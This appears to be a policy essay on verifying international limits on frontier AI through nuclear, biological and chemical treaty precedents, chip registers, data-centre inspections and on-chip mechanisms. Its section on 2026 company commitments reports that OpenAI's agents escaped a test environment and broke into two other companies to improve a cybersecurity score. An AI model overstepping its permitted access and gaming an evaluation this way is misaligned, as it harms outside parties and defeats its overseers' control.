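Until 1991, inspectors in practice visited only the sites that a state had declared. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and the agency inspected its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and always found the declared material there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly enriching uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors never entered. One of their methods used giant electromagnets, an approach the Americans had tried during the Second World War and abandoned as wasteful.

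After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries driving away with the magnets. In September Iraqi troops held another team in a car park for four days because it refused to hand over documents it had found about the weapons programme. Inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had planned to extract bomb material from the reactor fuel under safeguards.

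The agency then began looking for what states had not declared. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that the agency could demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. In 1997 the board adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that about 140 states now apply. These states must also report uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which can pick up microscopic particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone.

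The new approach allowed inspectors to detect a problem in North Korea 13 years before the country tested a bomb, but they had no power to stop it. North Korea told the agency in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

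An AI agreement that let inspectors see only declared data centres could repeat the mistake made in Iraq. A government could keep perfect records of those centres while training a banned model elsewhere. The agreement would therefore need to give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites and a way to find them, such as tracking chips from the factory.

### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and most of them have never built a nuclear weapon.

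The treaty deserves only part of the credit for the bomb spreading less than Kennedy warned. He was arguing for a test ban, which gave him a reason to describe the worst case, and he was counting countries that could build a bomb, many of which did not want one. Japan and West Germany relied on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret weapons programmes. But the treaty gave countries a way to check on each other, so a government could give up the bomb without fearing that its neighbours were building one.

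Nuclear weapons also spread slowly enough for diplomats to respond. The number of nuclear powers took almost 20 years to rise from one to five. Anthropic, by contrast, expected others to match its Mythos model within six to 18 months.

### The commercial objection

Governments ordered nuclear warheads, owned them and decided where to put them, but frontier AI is a product that companies sell to the public. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its release in 2022 and 100 million within months. Its maker and rival companies have released new versions every few months since. Governments saved money when they stopped building warheads, but a company that stops improving its models loses customers to its competitors.

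Horowitz and Kahn (2025), two specialists in military technology, make the fullest case against the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They think AI differs from nuclear technology in its range of uses, in how easily governments can restrict access to it and in how its value grows.

Nuclear technology has one dominant military use and one large civil use, power generation, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Almost any business can use AI, so limits on it affect far more people than limits on reactors do. Klyman and Piliero add that a country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, but that no similar line separates peaceful from harmful AI. For example, a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

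The line between civil and military nuclear technology is blurred. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and reaching the level a power station needs takes well over half the work of reaching the level a bomb needs. The NPT allows its members to run such plants, which is why governments argued for two decades about what Iran's were for. Inspectors manage this ambiguity by measuring how far the uranium has been enriched, but nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

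Anyone who wants a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn describe the IAEA's system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get, and they think AI has no such ingredient. Developers can copy a trained model endlessly, and many powerful models are free to download. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

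Finally, a country either has the bomb or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI's value rises gradually with its performance, so a state does not acquire it at a single moment. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might change this, but they consider the idea unproven.

How much this last difference matters depends on the danger. If the main fear is that terrorists will misuse AI, last year's model may be dangerous enough, and critics are right that a limit on new models would come too late. If the main fear is losing control of systems more capable than any that exist, only the most advanced projects matter, and one leaked older model does much less harm than one stolen bomb. Horowitz and Kahn also wrote in June 2025 that AI is "not a weapon at all", but a year later models were breaking into real computer systems without being told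 to.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of a few AI companies, who can each decide alone to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power. Gibbons notes that the harm from AI comes later and less directly, when people misuse a released model. Nuclear policy offers no rules about public release because governments never let the public have warheads, whereas AI developers have to decide whether to release each new product to the public.

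### Chips as the scarce material

Supporters of the comparison reply that AI does have a scarce ingredient, the advanced chip. Nvidia dominates the design of the best chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. TSMC in turn depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero, who are otherwise sceptical of the nuclear analogy, agree that both technologies rely on finite physical inputs. They estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that chips can be controlled in ways that data and algorithms cannot, because chips are tangible and come from few suppliers.

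Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers already take large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. They regard export controls as a way to gain time.

They also describe nuclear technology as dependent on rare raw materials, which overstates the contrast. Uranium ore is fairly common, but few countries had the industrial skill to enrich it or make plutonium from it, and that skill spread too. In the 1970s a Pakistani engineer, A. Q. Khan, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The nuclear cartel therefore also only delayed the technology's spread, though it did so by decades.

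A chip factory is probably even harder to copy than an enrichment plant. But chips give inspectors two problems that uranium does not, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors cannot find a hidden stock. And a trained model can be copied any number of times and spread without the chips used to train it, whereas every new bomb needs more fissile material.

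Chip scarcity gives governments some control over who can build the next generation of models, but very little over who can use existing ones. How much time this gives them depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed.

### Companies under nuclear safeguards

Private companies were part of the nuclear system from early on. They built most of the reactors in the Western world, and in countries such as Japan and West Germany private utilities ran them. Safeguards apply to private and government plants in the same way. Governments, rather than the companies, negotiated and signed the agreements with the IAEA, then passed laws that required companies to keep records and admit inspectors. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants on the same basis.

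During the NPT negotiations, West German and Japanese companies objected to inspections, fearing that inspectors would steal commercial secrets and that their American competitors, who faced no inspection, would gain an advantage. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil plants to IAEA inspection. The model agreement that the IAEA published in 1972 requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and to rely where possible on instruments at a limited number of "strategic points", where measurements reveal the most about the flow of material.

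An AI agreement could use the same solution. Inspectors would measure the use of computing power at a few points in a data centre without seeing the model or the code. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see both, which companies would find much harder to accept.

Klyman and Piliero point to another precedent, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. If governments had the same responsibility for AI, each would have a reason to control its own companies, whether or not those companies had agreed to anything.

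The nuclear precedent does not show how to restrain companies that know more about a technology than their governments do, because in the 1960s governments knew more about nuclear technology than any utility did. In 2026 the companies developing frontier AI know the most about it, and governments have to ask them what it can do.

### What companies and their employees agreed to in 2026

Some AI companies have asked for restraint, which the nuclear industry never did. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training and that developers might have to pace AI to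 give society time to adapt.

A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter calls only for preparation, not for a slowdown now. Dario Amodei signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

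One count quoted by thezvi found that the letter's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. They included several chief scientists and co-founders, so the letter had more support at the top than these figures suggest. But it doesn't commit the signatories or their employers to anything, and it argues that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

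In September, lawmakers who had written three of the strictest state AI laws in the United States urged the companies to work together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, named antitrust among the obstacles to a slowdown. Amodei and Altman both want slower progress, but a private deal between them to achieve it would be legally risky.

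The government brought Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI together on 29 September to sign the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. None of them limits the size of a training run or sets conditions for a release. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the signing, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

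The accord is voluntary, and "morally binding" means that a company risks only its reputation by breaking it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but says that it leaves important questions open. After meeting the administration's task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies will choose those auditors themselves. Under nuclear safeguards, a state may reject a particular inspector but cannot pick its own, and the inspectors report to an international board.

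The Paris Call of 9 November asks for somewhat more. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers of frontier models to three main things:

- They will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks.
- They will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
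- They will build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

The promise of a shutdown mechanism is the most concrete of these, and the most useful if a model behaves as OpenAI's did in July, but it includes no rule for when a company must use the mechanism. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which matters only in countries that have such standards. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, but nobody is responsible for checking whether any of these promises are kept.

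The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories of the declaration, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

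These documents do not require any company to train a smaller model or delay a release, but they show that many of the people who would have to comply with limits want them imposed. Their support makes a law easier to pass and enforce. The nuclear laboratories, by contrast, lobbied against a comprehensive test ban for decades.

Governments can also bind a company quickly. In June 2026 the American Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice. This power is much stronger than anything in the September accord, but it depends on one administration's judgement, without agreed criteria that a company or a foreign government could rely on.

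Companies can therefore support restraint and help design it. But only states were parties in the nuclear system, and the promises of 2026 give little reason to think companies could replace states. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the July letter, thinks an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Each government would have to bind its own companies. No Chinese company has signed the White House accord or the Paris Call.

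## The biological and chemical weapons treaties as a comparison

The industries that could make germ weapons or poison gas also make vaccines, beer, plastics and fertiliser, and most of the companies in them are private. In that respect they resemble commercial AI more than nuclear power does. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspections, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of private factories.

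### A ban without inspections

The United States renounced germ weapons on its own in November 1969. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site checks, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014). American officials saw little military value in germ weapons and assumed Moscow would have little reason to cheat.

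At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme. Soviet biology lagged behind the West's, and its scientists won support for genetic engineering by promising new weapons (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). They aimed to create bacteria and viruses better suited to military use than natural strains, such as bacteria that resisted antibiotics.

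Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1974. Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 research and production sites. Several plants could start making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that one insider, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science Kenneth Alibek, estimated the programme's total staff at about 70,000, including 40,000 at Biopreparat.

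In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980 but had no right to inspect the site. Meat can spread anthrax, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned for the ban on germ weapons. Meselson's team could not visit the city until 1992, by which time President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

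The wider programme came to light in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet germ weapons institute, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had accepted American inspectors at missile sites, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visits, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to visits when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

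This history weakens the case for relying on insiders to reveal violations of a treaty restricting AI research, as the MIRI draft partly does through interviews and whistleblowers. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on banned work for 14 years before a senior insider defected. Even then, as Zilinskas notes, the defectors could describe only the ostensibly civilian part. A closed state can keep secrets more easily than an open one, so an agreement that depended on insiders would constrain the United States more than China.

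Without inspections, countries that comply also struggle to prove it. Until 1971 American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the United States still had a secret germ weapons programme. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that the reports did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. But if Soviet leaders had believed the reports, they would have had no way under the treaty to check them.

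### Why the verification protocol failed

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, and an international body would have visited some of them and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July, saying that it would catch few violators while exposing American defensive research and companies' secrets, and governments never agreed on a protocol.

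*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rejection to concern about proprietary information. Daley also cites disputes over defensive research and export controls. Companies had particular reason to worry about biological inspections because their most valuable secret may be a living organism, which an inspector could carry away on a swab and a competitor could grow. An inspector with access to a trained AI model could likewise copy it, and a competitor could run it.

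Soviet refusal to admit inspectors and American indifference to the weapons explain the 1972 treaty's lack of inspections better than commercial secrets do. Commercial secrets cannot be the reason, because the modern biotechnology industry grew up after scientists developed the basic technique of genetic engineering in 1973. By 2001 Moscow had admitted cheating, but there was now a large industry with secrets to protect. AI already has an industry before any treaty exists.

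### Inspecting chemical companies

Governments began negotiating a complete ban on chemical weapons in Geneva in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted mandatory on-site inspections in 1987. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), modelled on the IAEA, carries out the inspections.

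The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that its owner intends to use as a weapon. For monitoring, it also sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how much use industry has for them.

| Schedule | What it contains | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and their closest ingredients, with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | A country may hold at most one tonne, for purposes such as research and medicine |
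| 2 | Chemicals with modest industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Companies typically declare plants that handle over one tonne a year, and inspections start at ten tonnes |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a poison gas in the First World War | Companies declare plants that make over 30 tonnes a year, and inspections start at 200 tonnes |

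As under nuclear safeguards, companies report to their own governments, which send the declarations to the OPCW. In routine inspections, OPCW teams visit declared plants at a few days' notice, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse, but it can lock papers in safes and cover sensitive equipment, a practice called managed access. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would embarrass the accuser.

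Chemical companies helped design this system. They already dealt with government inspectors who checked for pollution and accidents, so they knew how to show a visitor a plant without revealing a process. Some hosted trial inspections, and industry representatives endorsed a ban at a 1989 conference in Canberra. Vaynman and Volpe add that by the 1990s the industry was so mature that competitors could learn little from a visit. The companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical makers lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997.

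The "Chips for Peace" proposal for AI relies on the same incentive. But AI companies are less likely to agree that visitors would learn little, because their training methods are new and their rivals want them.

### The record of the chemical ban

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. No comparable international inspection has confirmed the destruction of a great power's nuclear warheads.

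The inspectors could verify only what countries declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, but investigators later found that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. The treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals omit chlorine because many industries and waterworks need it. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' UN mandate. In 2021 OPCW members imposed a mild penalty for the attacks on civilians by suspending Syria's voting rights.

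Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile. The following year, according to the British government, Russian operatives poisoned a former spy in England with the nerve agent Novichok. Novichok was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals until members added it in 2019. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, because the convention's ban does not depend on the lists. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad prohibition with technical thresholds that its members update.

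The chemical convention may also have had an easier task than the nuclear treaties. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states keep them because they are uniquely useful politically. Gas blows back on the troops who release it, and masks blunt its effect, so governments gave up little by banning it. The United States and China both expect a great deal from AI, so the chemical ban is better evidence that inspectors can work in private industry than that rivals will give up something they want.

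### Vaynman and Volpe's two scales

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* offers a general explanation of why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology on two scales:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use. It depends on what the two versions look like, whether their makers develop them in the same way, where their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other.
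- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the civil economy use the technology.

Inspectors need to see more when a technology has low distinguishability, meaning its military and civil versions look alike. Inspections also reveal more military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology has high integration, meaning it is used throughout the economy. Agreements are easiest when a technology is distinguishable and has few uses. A technology that is hard to distinguish and highly integrated falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a treaty needs close inspection but close inspection reveals too much.

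They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. In their judgement, 23 cases strongly support the theory, biological weapons since 1953 support it moderately, and five cases neither support nor contradict it. However, they rated the technologies and judged the fit with the theory themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone.

The most informative technologies are those whose position on the scales changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and long-range missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities. By the early 1970s its missiles sat in silos while its space rockets stood on open pads, and American analysts could easily tell them apart. This change, along with better reconnaissance satellites and Soviet parity with the United States, helps to explain why missile limits failed in 1964 and succeeded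 in 1972.

By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the armed forces and commercial companies increasingly depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that giving inspectors information about US space systems could create an unacceptable risk.

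| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civil use? | How widely is it used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Few uses | Limits that satellites could check, later with inspections |
| Enriched uranium | No | Few uses | Non-Proliferation Treaty with inspections |
| Chemicals | No | Few military uses, many civil ones | Ban with inspections |
| Germs since 1953 | No | Few military uses, many civil ones | Ban without inspections |
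| Frontier AI, in Vaynman and Volpe's view | No | Many military and civil uses | No treaty |

Chemical and biological weapons have identical ratings on the two scales but very different treaties. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to industry, because chemical companies had few secrets left and accepted inspectors, while biotechnology companies had many and resisted them. This is plausible, but it adds a third factor that the scales do not measure, the value of commercial secrets. Frontier AI is much closer to biotechnology on this factor.

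### Where frontier AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe place AI firmly in the dead zone because any sign of a system's purpose would be in its code, and the same technology will be used in weapons, offices and factories. In their 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they call the idea of an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. They argue that an inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft, whereas an inspector checking a leading AI model would probably have to see its algorithms and training data.

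One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware or verifiable markings. Missile silos are its precedent for separating military from civil technology through policy, though the superpowers dug them to protect missiles, not to help inspectors. The cartel might make later limits on AI weapons possible, but it would not limit the training of more capable models. The proposal also assumes that no country will gain a lasting lead, which is one of the main points in dispute about an AI race.

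Daley thinks the computing behind frontier AI "sits uneasily between the cases" of missile silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can see a large cluster of chips much as they can see a silo. But the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and a monitor could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Lamberth and Scharre consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could verify limits on some uses through intrusive inspections, rules about the visible features of weapons, or restrictions on computing hardware.

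Vaynman and Volpe's own appendix offers some evidence against this optimism, since it gives semiconductors and high-performance computers the same dead-zone ratings as AI. But these are quick, illustrative ratings of broad categories, and they do not rate giant clusters of AI chips separately.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a treaty would limit. If it banned certain military uses, inspectors would have to tell a model that plans deliveries from one that plans air strikes, and Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism would be justified. Under a compute cap, inspectors would need to know only whether a cluster was training a model above the cap or doing permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. That is a narrower problem, though still a difficult one. But the cap would not reduce integration, so inspectors would still have to enter some of the most secret and valuable sites in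 the economy. AI under a cap would therefore be more like aircraft, armoured vehicles and other technologies for which states have accepted inspections with strict limits on where and when inspectors may look.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could also escape the dead zone by limiting what they do with a technology instead of what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of gas and germs in war but allowed countries to keep making them. Violations of such a rule are much easier to see, but other states can respond only after the damage is done. That might be acceptable for an AI-guided attack on a ship. A ban on use would offer little protection against losing control of an AI system, which could happen while its developer was still testing it.

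## Checking an agreement on AI chips and data centres

To enforce a compute cap, each government would have to find out where the other's advanced chips are and what they are being used for. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on AI's growing role in developing its successors, argues that this is much harder than checking limits on other technologies. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause, and it expects that it would slow down or stop if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

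Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Their inputs are also general-purpose, so the chips used to train a banned model can also be used to answer customers' questions. The temptation to cheat is enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Governments have built verification systems for complex technologies, and Anthropic cited the INF Treaty, but the infrastructure and the trust took decades to build. "We don't have that long," it wrote. Anthropic's essay never mentions China, but Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that a global pause is out of reach without Beijing.

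Much of that delay was political. Once Gorbachev accepted inspections, American inspectors arrived at the Votkinsk missile plant within seven months of the INF Treaty's signing.

### What outsiders can already see

How easily a developer can hide a training run depends on its size. The largest AI data centres are very conspicuous. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computers at a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis can draw 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

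Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts recognise a data centre in satellite images by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They count the fans and measure their diameter to estimate how much heat the site can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. About 80% of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, the group once got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building because it had misidentified the coolers.

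The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a 221-megawatt site in the same region whose chips only "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A missile silo's purpose is clear, but analysts who find a data centre may not know who uses it, let alone whether it is training a model.

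By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are the hardest to find. Intelligence agencies, which have better images and other sources, can presumably find more.

The table estimates how large a site would have to be to finish a training run in 100 days, assuming that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Power per chip ranges from 0.85 kilowatts, calculated from the figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), to 2.1 kilowatts at Horinger.

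| Training run | H100 chips needed | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the cap in the MIRI draft) | about 120 | 0.1–0.25 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,200 | 1–2.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 12,000 | 10–25 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 120,000 | 100–250 megawatts |

Chips never reach full speed in practice, so a real site would need to be two or three times larger. Satellites could help to enforce a cap near today's frontier, but even with sites that large they would be almost useless for enforcing the MIRI draft's lower cap. Anthropic's comparison with silos is therefore wrong about the largest training runs and right about small ones. A low cap would do more to limit capability, but inspectors could enforce it only by tracking the chips themselves.

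### Baker's case for preparation

The claim that preparation can make these problems manageable goes back to Baker's 2023 study. It examined the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under the INF Treaty and the two START treaties, and the sensor network for the test ban. None had a known major failure. States made at most a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which the systems detected. Weaker earlier systems did fail. IAEA inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, although each of the weapons programmes they missed came to light or ended before it produced a bomb.

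That success is based on very few cases. Even if a system caught three violators out of three, its true detection rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence, and nobody can count undetected violations. Baker's example of a detected violation is the development of a banned type of missile. If this refers to the Russian cruise missile of the 2010s, inspectors did not detect it, because the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

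Baker considered why companies and governments might refuse to let anyone check their AI chips, and compared each reason with an obstacle that nuclear negotiators had overcome.

- **Secrecy.** States might have to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.
- **Cost.** Rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.
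- **Lack of precedent.** The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a state.

Baker therefore recommended that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and that governments start an incomplete system of checks early, with the legal powers to expand it quickly. The argument covers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it leaves open whether governments would want an agreement.

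*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) later worked out the methods in more detail. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also interviewed 18 experts.

### A register of chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Each chip would be entered in a register when it was made, and its owner would report every sale, move and disposal, much as the New START parties reported on their missiles.

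Few factories make advanced chips, which makes an agreement easier to check. Huawei makes China's main alternative to foreign chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply of the necessary memory.

A register would show where chips are but not how they are being used. It would also reveal a country's computing power to rivals, including any that its armed forces use. Governments could start registering new chips with existing technology, but they would also have to find those already sold. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If a register missed 1% of that computing power, the equivalent of 150,000 H100s, the unregistered chips could complete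 a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 11 weeks at full speed.

Buyers can get around existing controls on chips. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites three men whom Singapore charged in February 2025 with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. It also cites a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. A register would therefore have to record who rents chips as well as who owns them.

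### Inspecting data centres

Inspections are the technical method closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately, with inspectors visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. But visits could reveal a site's layout, equipment and weak points, which would help a rival sabotage it.

Inspectors could also partly address the problem of general-purpose chips by restricting how the chips connect. Chips in a large training run must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers contain very little. A site could therefore keep fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow links between groups. It could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would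 not have to see any code.

### Mechanisms on the chips

A chip could help to prove its location. Servers at known places would send it a message, and it would sign the reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after a server sent its message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. This method would reveal only a rough location, and it would fail if someone extracted the key.

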